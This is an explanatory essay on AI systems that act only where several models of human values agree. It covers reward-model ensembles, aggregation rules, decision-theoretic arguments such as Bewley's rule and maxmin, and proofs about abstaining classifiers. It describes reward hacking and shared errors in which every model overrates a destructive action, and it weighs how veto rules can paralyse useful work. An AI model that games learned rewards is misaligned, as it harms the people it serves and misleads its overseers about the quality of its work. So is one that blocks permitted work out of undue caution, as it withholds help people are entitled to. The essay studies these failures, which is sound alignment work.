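# Acting only where many plausible models of human values agree

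## What it means to act only where value models agree

An AI system that acts for people needs an estimate of what those people would count as a good result. A value model is anything that supplies this estimate by scoring actions or outcomes. The most familiar kind is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements and then use to score another system's outputs. Value models are often wrong, and nobody can list in advance all the cases where they will be. One response is to build several and let the system act only where all of them approve. Otherwise, it does nothing, asks a person or follows a routine its operators already trust. Softer versions combine the models' scores into one and lower it where the models disagree.

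### Why hold more than one model

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict the marks. The usual assumption about how scores turn into marks, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two scores. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

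Many scoring functions fit the same ratings. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. This is always true in the ideal case where raters see everything relevant and err only in the random way the statistical model assumes, because unlimited comparisons are then enough to identify the best policy, according to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

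Real raters supply a small sample of judgements, some of them mistaken. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a learned model must extrapolate from the responses raters saw to new responses, from the prompts developers chose to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to everybody else. Different models extrapolate differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely varying scores for one plain answer about who created Superman. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models' accuracies on held-out data similar to the training data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two tasks, two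 models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

Picking one of these models and optimising it hard is risky because the search for a high score also favours options that the model overestimates. The result can be reward hacking, which means raising a learned score without raising the quality it should measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a close fit to the training data doesn't guarantee how a model will perform once it becomes the target of optimisation. To illustrate the risk, Banerjee and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of estimates for three options, of which the worst had the least reliable estimate. A policy that took the estimates at face value did worse than random choice in 39% of the runs, compared with 0.15% for a policy that discounted unreliable estimates.

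### The rules, worked through one example

Suppose someone asks a software assistant to improve a messy archive of family photographs. The default action is to leave the archive alone. The assistant considers three other actions. It has three value models, together called an ensemble, that all fit what it has seen of the owner's wishes.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
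|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First: caption the photos | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Second: delete near-duplicates | 9 | 8 | −1 | 5.33 | −1 | −4.78 |
| Third: publish the archive | 10 | −6 | −8 | −1.33 | −8 | −33.78 |

Write $u_i(a)$ for model $i$'s score of action $a$ minus its score for the default, and let there be $k$ models. Under the agreement rule, the system may take action $a$ only if

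$$u_i(a) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,k$$

Only captioning passes. A looser version of the rule requires agreement from only a stated share of the models. If that share is two thirds, deleting near-duplicates also passes. The rule determines which actions are permitted, and if it permits several, the choice among them has to be made some other way.

Aggregation rules turn the scores into one number instead, which the system then maximises. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, set out the three in common use:

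$$\text{mean:}\quad \bar u(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} u_i(a)$$

$$\text{worst-case:}\quad \min_i u_i(a)$$

$$\text{variance-penalised:}\quad \bar u(a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(u_i(a)-\bar u(a)\big)^2$$

Deleting near-duplicates has the highest mean score, 5.33. Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a cautious rule, since one model that badly overrates an action can raise its average enough for it to be chosen. Worst-case aggregation chooses captioning, whose lowest score is 1, as the agreement rule does. This is because, if any actions beat the default in every model, the action with the highest minimum must be one of them. But if Model 1 is right, this caution gives the owner 2 when 9 was available, to avoid a loss of 1 that would not have happened. Whether that trade is reasonable is a question for decision theory.

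With the variance penalty the outcome hangs on λ. Below 0.2 deletion still wins; above 0.2 captioning does. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three aggregation rules are special or approximate cases of one formula,

$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-u_i(a)/\beta}\Big)$$

which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. At β = 10 deletion scores 4.25 and captioning 1.32; at β = 1 they score 0.10 and 1.24. The variance penalty equals this formula when the scores follow a bell curve and λ = 1/(2β), and elsewhere it can overshoot. At β = 1 the matching λ is 0.5, and the penalty puts deletion at −4.78, far below the −1 that the harshest of the three models gives it. Hahami and colleagues observe that no weighting of the ensemble's own scores could justify a figure under its minimum.

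Subtracting the default's score matters because each model may have its own arbitrary zero, which would make a minimum across raw scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Measuring every score from a common default also removes the arbitrary constant. Units are a separate problem. If all of Model 3's scores are multiplied by ten, the mean switches from favouring deletion to favouring captioning (4.33 against 2.33), while the agreement rule's result stays the same because it depends only on signs.

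Deferral to a person adds a third response to "act" and "don't act". The system asks about an action when some models approve and others do not:

$$\min_i u_i(a) \le 0 < \max_i u_i(a)$$

The assistant could ask whether the owner would mind losing near-duplicates. If the owner would not, Model 3 is ruled out, and deletion is acceptable under both Models 1 and 2. If the owner would mind, Models 1 and 2 are ruled out, and the assistant writes captions. Asking this one question recovers most of the benefit that would have been lost by being cautious, as long as a person is there to answer and answers correctly.

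If a fourth model is added that scores captioning at −0.1, no action passes and the assistant leaves the archive alone, even though this objection is a tenth the size of the one that stopped the deletion. Adding a model to a unanimity rule can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. A tolerance would help. If the rule permitted any action that no model scores below −0.2, captioning would be allowed again and deletion would still be blocked. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and setting it at −1.5 would allow the deletion too. Operators whose system never does anything will feel some pressure to keep loosening the tolerance.

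The assistant could also rewrite every photograph in a format that looks sharper on screen and discard the originals. All four models score this action at 12, but its true value to the owner is −20. Its mean and minimum are both 12, and its variance is zero. It therefore passes the agreement rule, wins under every aggregation rule, and triggers no question, since the models don't disagree. Coste and colleagues note that worst-case aggregation protects against overestimates as long as at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate the action, but here all four do. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example on a smaller scale, in which every reward model in their ensemble rates a long-winded reply as good even though it fails to answer the user.

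So whether the strategy works depends on three issues. The first is safety, meaning when and under what assumptions requiring agreement prevents harmful actions. The second is paralysis, meaning how often every action worth taking is rejected by at least one model. The third is shared error, where most or all of the models are wrong about the same case. Using more varied models makes shared error less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a useful action will be blocked.

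### One person's values, or several people's

So far, the table's columns have been three guesses about one owner's values, at most one of them exactly right. Model 3's −1 may then be a mistake that more evidence would correct. But the columns could also be correct models of three relatives who share the archive, in which case the −1 is a real loss to one of them that more data won't remove.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses one variance to measure disagreement across an ensemble of learned value estimates for an action, and a separate variance to measure disagreement among different people's ratings of that action. The two formulas have the same form, but more training data should reduce only the disagreement within the ensemble.

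Standard practice tends to blur the distinction. *RewardUQ* (2026) divides uncertainty into lack of knowledge and irreducible randomness. It adopts the common assumption that one fixed reward function underlies all the labels and that the randomness comes only from the labelling. Under that assumption, disagreement between two raters who want different things is treated as random noise. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data don't record who gave which judgement, a single reward model trained on enough comparisons ranks options by Borda count, that is, by how often each option wins when compared with the others.

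Across the three relatives' preferences among the three original actions, deletion wins four of its six pairwise comparisons, captioning wins three and publication wins two. A single reward model fitted to the family's pooled comparisons would therefore rank deletion first, and its ranking would not show the third relative's objection. An ensemble would not necessarily show it either. Ten copies trained on the same pooled data with different random seeds vary in how they extrapolate, but none of them need reflect the third relative's preferences. An ensemble represents different people only if developers build it to do so. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses eight reward models per dataset that are meant to capture distinct patterns of preference. A veto in such an ensemble is more like a political right than a safety margin, and it needs a different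 justification.

### Filters and objectives

The agreement rule can serve as a filter or as an objective, and the two are easy to confuse. When it is a filter, something else proposes actions, and the value models are used only to block those that fail. When it is an objective, the system tries to maximize the models' combined score.

In the photograph example, suppose the proposal generator produces the destructive sharpening once in a thousand tries. An assistant that draws one proposal and carries it out if every model approves will ruin the archive about 0.1% of the time. An assistant that draws a thousand proposals and keeps the highest scorer will ruin it about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The models, the veto and the shared error are the same in both cases. The second procedure, best-of-n sampling, is a standard way to get better answers from a language model.

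Singha points out that safety monitors filter out forbidden actions but do not correct a faulty reward, so a system can respect every constraint and still hack the reward. If developers train the source of the proposals to get past a filter, the filter also shapes what is proposed.

### Where the proposal came from

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) contains two early statements of the idea in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators intend. The paper, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists eight open problems.

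They call one of them inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of making a learning system detect and report the cases that its training data leave undecided. They illustrate it with an old story, which they call a parable, about an army classifier for Soviet and American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. A better system would keep both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, and would ask a person for the label when it met an American tank in bright light. The agenda models this on "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. In that framework, the learner answers only when all its remaining plausible hypotheses agree. Taylor set out the rules in a 2016 conference talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address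 AI Risk* (2017). The learner fails outright if it gives an answer that is off by more than a set tolerance. It may decline to answer and see a label instead, but it should not do so too often. Taylor said the main difficulty is that the guarantees need the true hypothesis to be in the learner's set, and in reality it won't be. Efficient methods also existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

The other relevant problem is conservative concepts. A system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked to make a screwdriver, may produce something tiny and useless that it still classifies as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues wanted a concept that excludes such edge cases, and suggested defining it as the set of unambiguously positive instances, which ties it directly to the ambiguity problem. They also saw the opposite failure, in which the concept is so narrow that it admits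 only the 10,000 screwdrivers already seen and the system can make nothing new.

The idea of conservative concepts is slightly older than the 2016 agenda, since Christiano (2016) was commenting on the page *conservative concept* in March of that year. That page contains an early warning about using such a concept as an objective. Under strong enough optimisation, even a narrow and sensible category may include some dangerous instances, and a search for the most extreme member will tend to find them. The agenda treats restraint in optimisation as a separate problem. In one proposal it discusses, the system chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the best one.

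Steven Byrnes applied the veto within a single agent in the 2020 post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. Byrnes imagined a plan as an assembly of familiar pieces, each with its own prediction of reward. An adjustable rule combines these predictions, ranging from taking the minimum, through the mean, to the maximum. When the rule takes the minimum, any one piece can veto the plan. Byrnes saw that the agent would need "do nothing" as an acceptable default, and a threshold that nobody yet knew how to set. Byrnes also agreed in the comments that doing nothing forever when every option looks bad would eventually be a poor strategy. From 2023, Coste and colleagues, and Eisenstein and colleagues, tested related rules on reward models for language models.

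### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Decision theory can show whether it is reasonable to demand unanimity, given stated principles about choice under uncertainty, but not how often a given ensemble will meet the hard cases. Proofs can guarantee results for every case their assumptions cover, but most assume that one model in the set is correct. This excludes cases like the sharpened photographs, where no model is correct. Controlled experiments don't require that assumption, but experimenters need some way to know the true value. Coste and colleagues, for instance, used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so their results are about agreement with that model.

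Much of the practical work assumes, as Singha states explicitly, that the expected gap between the learned reward and the true one stays below some increasing function of the disagreement between models. For the sharpened photographs, the disagreement is zero and the gap is 32. Measurements of shared error can help show how common such cases are, though results for one family of models may not hold for another. Where the models stand for different people, data on how far people's values agree can help show how likely paralysis is. If some fraction of the public objects to nearly everything, a system that needs unanimous approval could do very little, even with a perfect model of each person.

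## Arguments from decision theory for and against requiring unanimity

The agreement rule has a close relative in economics. Sometimes a person has too little information to settle on one probability for an event but can narrow it down to a set. In a working paper of 1986, published in 2002, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for that situation: leave the status quo only if the change has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Hill (2018) lists it among the models of choice that build in a tendency to stick to the status quo. If $C$ is the set of admissible probabilities, switching from $g$ to $f$ requires

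$$E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } p \in C$$

Bewley's rule can be applied to value models by treating which model is right as the uncertain event. A probability $p$ then gives each model $i$ a weight $p_i$, and the expected gain from action $a$ over the default is $\sum_i p_i u_i(a)$. Suppose every weighting is admissible, including those that put all the weight on one model. The expected gain is then positive under every weighting exactly when every $u_i(a)$ is positive, because a weighted average is never below the lowest score. The agreement rule is therefore Bewley's rule for someone with no idea which value model is right.

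Someone with some idea of how likely each model is to be right could use a smaller set of weightings. In the photograph example, deleting near-duplicates scored 9, 8 and −1 under Models 1, 2 and 3. Deletion passes Bewley's rule as long as no weighting in the set gives Model 3 a weight of 8/9 or more.

### Bewley's rule and maxmin expected utility

Worst-case aggregation also has a precedent in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989) starts with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns hold 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B's split is unknown. Correctly betting on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits this pattern, because the chances of drawing black and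 of drawing red from urn B would both have to be below one half.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. The rule, maxmin expected utility, picks the option for which

$$\min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

is highest. Suppose the set runs from 40% to 60% black and utility is just dollars. A bet on urn A is worth $50 and a bet on urn B $40, so a maxmin chooser who holds a ticket for urn B would pay up to $10 to exchange it. Under Bewley's rule the same person keeps whichever ticket they already have, since the urn B ticket is worth anything from $40 to $60 and neither ticket is better throughout.

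Each rule relaxes a different axiom of standard expected utility theory. Bewley's drops completeness, which requires every pair of options to be ranked. Maxmin ranks every pair but weakens independence. Independence requires that if $f$ is at least as good as $g$, then a lottery offering $f$ or some third option $h$ is at least as good as the same lottery with $g$ in place of $f$. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when $h$ has a certain outcome.

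Full independence rules out a preference for hedging. Let $f$ yield 1 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, and let $g$ do the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the two states may be indifferent between $f$ and $g$. An even mixture of $g$ with $f$ yields ½ in both states, while mixing $f$ with itself leaves all the uncertainty in place. It seems reasonable to prefer the first mixture, but full independence requires indifference between the two.

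Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, argue that unanimity and maxmin belong together. They call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. Their Consistency condition requires every objectively rational preference to be subjectively rational too. Their Caution condition requires the chooser to rate a sure option at least as highly as an uncertain one unless there are objective grounds for preferring the uncertain one. Given these conditions and some standard axioms, objective rationality follows the unanimity rule and subjective rationality follows maxmin, with both rules using the same set of probabilities. Maxmin then completes the unanimous ranking when someone has to decide without unanimity.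 They consider Caution much more demanding than Consistency, and they offer their axioms only as suggestions, since people differ over which arguments they find convincing.

This matters for the agreement rule because unanimity alone does not favour the default. When the models disagree about an action, unanimity does not rank it against the default. Choosing the default therefore needs a further premise, and Caution provides one only if the default is a sure thing. Subtracting each model's score for the default from all its scores makes the default look like a sure thing, but only because the subtraction sets its score to 0 in every model.

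### When the default does harm

Suppose the assistant knows that the disk holding the photographs is failing. Two value models give different estimates of how much the owner would mind losing them. Copying the photographs to another service costs a small fee. Assume for now that the two models share a scale and a zero point.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the archive alone | −10 | 0 | −10 |
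| Copy it | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gain from copying | 9 | −1 | −1 |

If leaving the archive alone is the default, Model 2 blocks the copy and the photographs are lost. If copying is the default, Model 1 blocks a switch to leaving the archive alone. Each model ranks the options the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on which option is the default.

Maxmin selects copying when applied to the first two rows, but doing nothing when applied to the gains in the third row, since 0 is greater than −1. Subtracting the default's score has hidden that inaction might be a disaster. The unsubtracted scores can be used instead only if the models' zeros mean the same thing, which trained reward models don't guarantee.

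A defender of unanimity can reply that the rule guarantees only that no model in the set rates the outcome below the default, not that the outcome is good. The guarantee is then only as good as the default, so the choice of default needs its own argument. Experience can sometimes supply one, since a routine the owner has lived with for years has evidence behind it that an untried plan lacks. The default could also be an action, such as a nightly backup or a message to the owner. I think this reply answers the objection where somebody can vouch for a default in advance, but not in an emergency nobody has foreseen.

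### When one model blocks everything

A single pessimistic model can block every action, however many others rate it favorably. Even in less extreme cases, a veto can seem to sacrifice too much, as it may when captioning beats deletion in the photograph example.

Other cautious rules would avoid that loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish their criterion from the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best available option. Captioning falls short of the best option by 8, 7 and 0 under the three models, and deletion by 1, 0 and 2, so minimax regret picks deletion. A person therefore has a reason to demand unanimity only if they fear a bad result more than missing a good one.

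Gilboa and colleagues (2010) acknowledge the common complaint that judging an act by its worst case is unreasonable when the set contains everything the evidence allows. The natural repair is to use a smaller set. Without the Caution axiom, their framework lets the chooser apply maxmin to fewer probabilities than the unanimity test uses. If no admissible weighting gives Model 3 more than one half, deletion's lowest expected score is 3.5 and captioning's is 1, so maxmin selects deletion.

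With such a cap, the size of an objection also matters. If Model 3 scored deletion at −100, deletion could pass only if the cap were below about 7%. But somebody has to set the cap, and setting it low amounts to betting that the objecting model is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics, and call both subjective.

### When separate vetoes block a good package

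Suppose that two value models score two actions, A and B, relative to doing neither, and that the actions don't interfere with each other, so their scores add.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| A or B, by coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agreement rule blocks A and B individually, although both models approve of doing them together. A system that considers actions one at a time therefore scores 0, when doing both would score 2 under either model. Maximising the mean score avoids the problem, since A and B each raise it by 1. The coin toss is an odder case because the plan has a positive expected score under both models, yet the rule would block either action once the coin had landed.

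The best reply is to apply the rule to whole plans. This permits A and B together, but it takes more computation, since 20 candidate actions can be combined in more than a million ways. The system must also commit to the whole plan. If it does A and then applies the rule again, B is blocked because it scores −1 under Model 1. That leaves a total of 3 under Model 1 and −1 under Model 2, the same result that was blocked at the start because of its score under Model 2. An interruption between the two actions would have the same effect.

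Packages can also allow actions that ought to fail. If C scores 2 under both models, then A and C together score 5 and 1, so A passes when it is packaged with C. One remedy is to accept any part that passes on its own first, then judge the rest with that part already in place. C is then accepted, A alone still fails, and A with B still passes.

### When models agree for incompatible reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that unanimity can be a poor reason for society to adopt a preference. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, but they cannot both be right. If each gave himself an even chance, each would expect −2 from the duel.

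Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, uses "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice but hold opposing beliefs and values about it. Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to bridge the river that separates it from a fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end their old way of life and are glad of it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons, and Mongin concludes that their agreement carries no normative weight. It gives no reason to oppose the bridge either.

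Suppose an act leads to outcome $c$ if event $E$ happens and to $c'$ otherwise, and a second act does the reverse. If one person prefers $c$ and thinks $E$ likely, while another prefers $c'$ and thinks $E$ unlikely, both choose the first act. Mongin shows that in the standard theory, two people whose probabilities differ and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will have infinitely many such agreements.

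Value models can agree for conflicting reasons if their scores mix forecasts with values. One model might approve of deleting duplicates because it treats the owner as wanting them gone and the deletion as permanent. A second might also approve because it treats the owner as wanting them kept but assumes that a backup exists. The two models disagree about whether the files can be recovered, so one of the approvals rests on a false belief.

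Economists have proposed several ways to restrict the unanimity principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) count unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that society's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted sums of the individuals'. An earlier result had shown that no such aggregation is possible under the unrestricted principle. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) report that both Mongin and the 2004 paper attribute this impossibility to spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, do not require people to agree on probabilities. Besides unanimity, they require only that some single belief would justify everyone's preference if everyone held it. The duel fails this test because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

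Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own, and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. An observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, both drew white, so the observer can be certain that the number is even, contrary to what both believe. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the 2004 repair, which can require society to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know.

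The most direct way to keep value models from agreeing only because their forecasts conflict is to make one shared forecast of an action's consequences and have each model score only the outcomes. But an error in the shared forecast would affect every model, and Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can arise even when there is no uncertainty about outcomes.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

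The main rival to unanimity gives every theory of value a say in proportion to its probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people unsure which moral theory is correct should handle that uncertainty much as they handle uncertainty about facts. Where the theories allow it, they should maximise expected choiceworthiness,

$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(a)$$

where $CW_i(a)$ is how choiceworthy theory $i$ takes action $a$ to be and $p_i$ is the probability that theory $i$ is correct. With equal probabilities this is the mean, which favours deleting the duplicates. If Models 1 and 2 split the remaining probability equally, deletion stays ahead of captioning until Model 3's probability reaches 7/9, or about 78%.

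The formula handles packages well and doesn't depend on a default, but it requires scores that are comparable across theories. A person's preferences determine their utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary. Changing one theory's zero adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking of options stays the same. Changing its unit, however, changes how much the theory influences the ranking. The agreement rule doesn't depend on units, which is probably the strongest theoretical argument for it.

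MacAskill and colleagues discuss several ways of dealing with theories that share no unit. One, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options. Applied to the four options in the photograph example, it gives deletion an average of 1.14 and captioning 0.32. Multiplying all of Model 3's scores by ten no longer makes any difference, but changing the set of options does. If publishing the archive is removed, deletion's lead over captioning shrinks from 0.82 to 0.44, even though neither action has changed.

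Expected choiceworthiness can also give an extreme theory a veto, a problem known as fanaticism. If a theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and scores captioning at −10 million, it lowers captioning's expected score by 10, enough to rule captioning out. Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes cause the same problem in ordinary decisions. Under the agreement rule, a theory included in the set has the same veto whether it scores captioning at −10 million or at −0.1.

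### When maximising a mixture goes wrong

The usual reason for distrusting a system that maximises an average of value functions is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that this distrust is justified only under particular conditions.

Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. One value function gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the first and 49.9% to the second, so maximising the mixture sends it to the left square permanently. Committing to the more probable function is a better bet than shuttling between the two ends, though it looks unfair when the other function is almost as likely to be correct. This holds even for someone who cares only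 about the right square, if they don't yet know which function will turn out more probable. Shuttling puts the robot on the right for a quarter of its turns, while committing gives an even chance that it spends all of them there. The same reasoning applies to the left.

The agreement rule's result here depends on when it is applied. Before the probabilities are known, both functions favour committing to whichever proves more probable. Once they are known, going left gains nothing under the second function, so a rule that requires a strict gain under every model blocks it.

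Armstrong then gives several reasons why real cases seem more dangerous. The true value function may be complicated, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses gives it too little probability, or it may be missing from the candidates. It may be hard to satisfy, in which case the robot puts its effort into easier functions. It may also have diminishing returns that the candidates leave out. If the $n$th turn on a square is worth roughly $1/(\log n + 1)$ instead of 1, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities are.

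The available options matter as well. If a square worth 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second is added, a robot maximizing the mixture chooses it, because its expected value is 0.60 against 0.50 for the left square. Both functions gain. If that square is replaced with one worth 1.5 and −0.1, the robot chooses the new square, at 0.70, even though it is worse under the second function than doing nothing. The agreement rule would accept the 0.7 and 0.5 square and reject this one. Armstrong first described the bad cases as negative-sum. A commenter suggested that they are instead the cases where any function falls below its default, which is the agreement rule's test, and Armstrong conceded that the negative-sum description was wrong. Armstrong also remarked that default states are "somewhat tricky and often subjective to define".

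*When Goodharting is optimal* concludes that Goodhart effects need not cause undue fear if four conditions hold: (1) the system uses a probability-weighted mixture of the candidate functions instead of the single most likely one, (2) the true function is among the candidates and its probability is not unfairly penalized, (3) the functions are on comparable scales, and (4) any diminishing returns are built in. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet. The agreement rule also loses its guarantee if the true function is missing, but it doesn't require that function to have a fair probability, because a function with a probability of 1% can veto an action just as one with 90% can.

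An earlier post by Armstrong, *All I know is Goodhart*, takes up a case in which the system has only a proxy $V$ for the true value $U$. Write the error as $W = U - V$. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in expectation and the best policy is to maximise the proxy blindly. Usually, though, people know something more, namely that pushing the proxy to its limit would be worse than the default policy $\pi_0$. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that maximises the proxy, this knowledge implies

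$$E[W \mid \pi_0] - E[W \mid \pi_V] > E[V \mid \pi_V] - E[V \mid \pi_0] \ge 0$$

The errors that satisfy this no longer cancel, so the system stops maximising $V$ alone.

This may not give much protection. Suppose the default has an accurate proxy score of 0, a moderate policy scores 6 and an extreme one scores 10. Learning that the extreme policy is worse than the default makes the moderate one the best choice. But if another extreme policy scores 9.9, and its error is unrelated to the first one's, the system will choose that policy instead. A commenter on the post made this objection and added that the restriction does little unless something is known about how errors on different policies are related.

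## Proofs about predicting or generating only where models agree

Most proofs about agreement assume that one model in the set is correct. The consequences of this assumption are clearest in classification, where a system gives each case one of two labels. For a value model, each case is a proposed action, and the labels are "the person would approve" and "the person would not approve".

### Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees

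In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) considered learners that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its yes and no answers are never wrong. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also want the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability it answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of cases.

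Their learner picks up complicated concepts, such as who counts as a dependant under US tax rules, from a teacher who splits each one into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples so far and answers only when all of those formulas agree. It also discards any training example on which an earlier part is still undecided, so uncertainty about one part doesn't cause errors in learning the next. If asked about a case as rare as a taxpayer's orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter, it can answer "I don't know" instead of misclassifying her.

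*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) develops a general theory of classification with an option to abstain. It assumes a class $F$ of hypotheses, each of which labels every possible case, and one of which, $f^*$, is always right. After $m$ labelled examples, $V$ is the set of hypotheses that fit all of them. The classifier answers a new case $x$ only if every hypothesis in $V$ gives $x$ the same label.

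This rule never gives a wrong answer. The examples are labeled correctly, so $f^*$ fits them and belongs to $V$. If all of $V$ agrees on $x$, the shared answer is $f^*(x)$, which is correct.

The rule also has the highest coverage of any rule guaranteed to avoid errors. If another rule answers a case $x$ on which $V$ is split, at least one hypothesis in $V$ gives $x$ the opposite label. That hypothesis fits everything the system has seen, so it could be the true one, which would make the answer wrong.

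The proof that no answer is wrong doesn't use probability, so it holds for every new case, including cases unlike anything in the training data and cases chosen by an adversary. Under distribution shift, the system may abstain more often, but it still won't give wrong answers. This guarantee is much stronger than most in machine learning, and it depends entirely on $f^*$ being in the class.

Coverage here counts unanimous rejections as well as unanimous approvals, so a system that acts only on unanimous approval will act less often than its coverage suggests. A system that is allowed a few mistakes can answer more often. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a family of rules that ranges from answering only when completely certain to answering everything.

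### What certainty costs in a simple case

Suppose the owner of the photo archive is happy to lose one of two near-duplicates whenever their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above some threshold. The assistant doesn't know the threshold, but the owner has judged 99 pairs. The most similar pair the owner wanted to keep scores 0.71, and the least similar pair the owner was willing to reduce to one photo scores 0.73. Any threshold between these fits the data. The assistant therefore deletes one photo from any pair that scores above 0.73, keeps both photos if the pair scores below 0.71, and asks about anything in between.

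If similarities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true threshold is $t$, the gap left by $m$ labelled pairs has an expected width of

$$\frac{2 - t^{m+1} - (1-t)^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

For most thresholds this is very close to $2/(m+1)$, or 2% for 99 pairs. An argument in Hanneke (2015), *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, gives the same rate without assuming an even spread. If we hold out one of $m+1$ labelled pairs at random, the other $m$ leave it undecided only if it is the closest pair to the threshold on its side. At most two pairs can be, so the chance of holding one of them out is at most $2/(m+1)$.

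A system that always answered, with its threshold in the middle of the gap, would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. A system using the agreement rule therefore asks roughly four questions for every error it prevents. This is worthwhile when a wrong answer destroys a photograph and the owner is available to reply.

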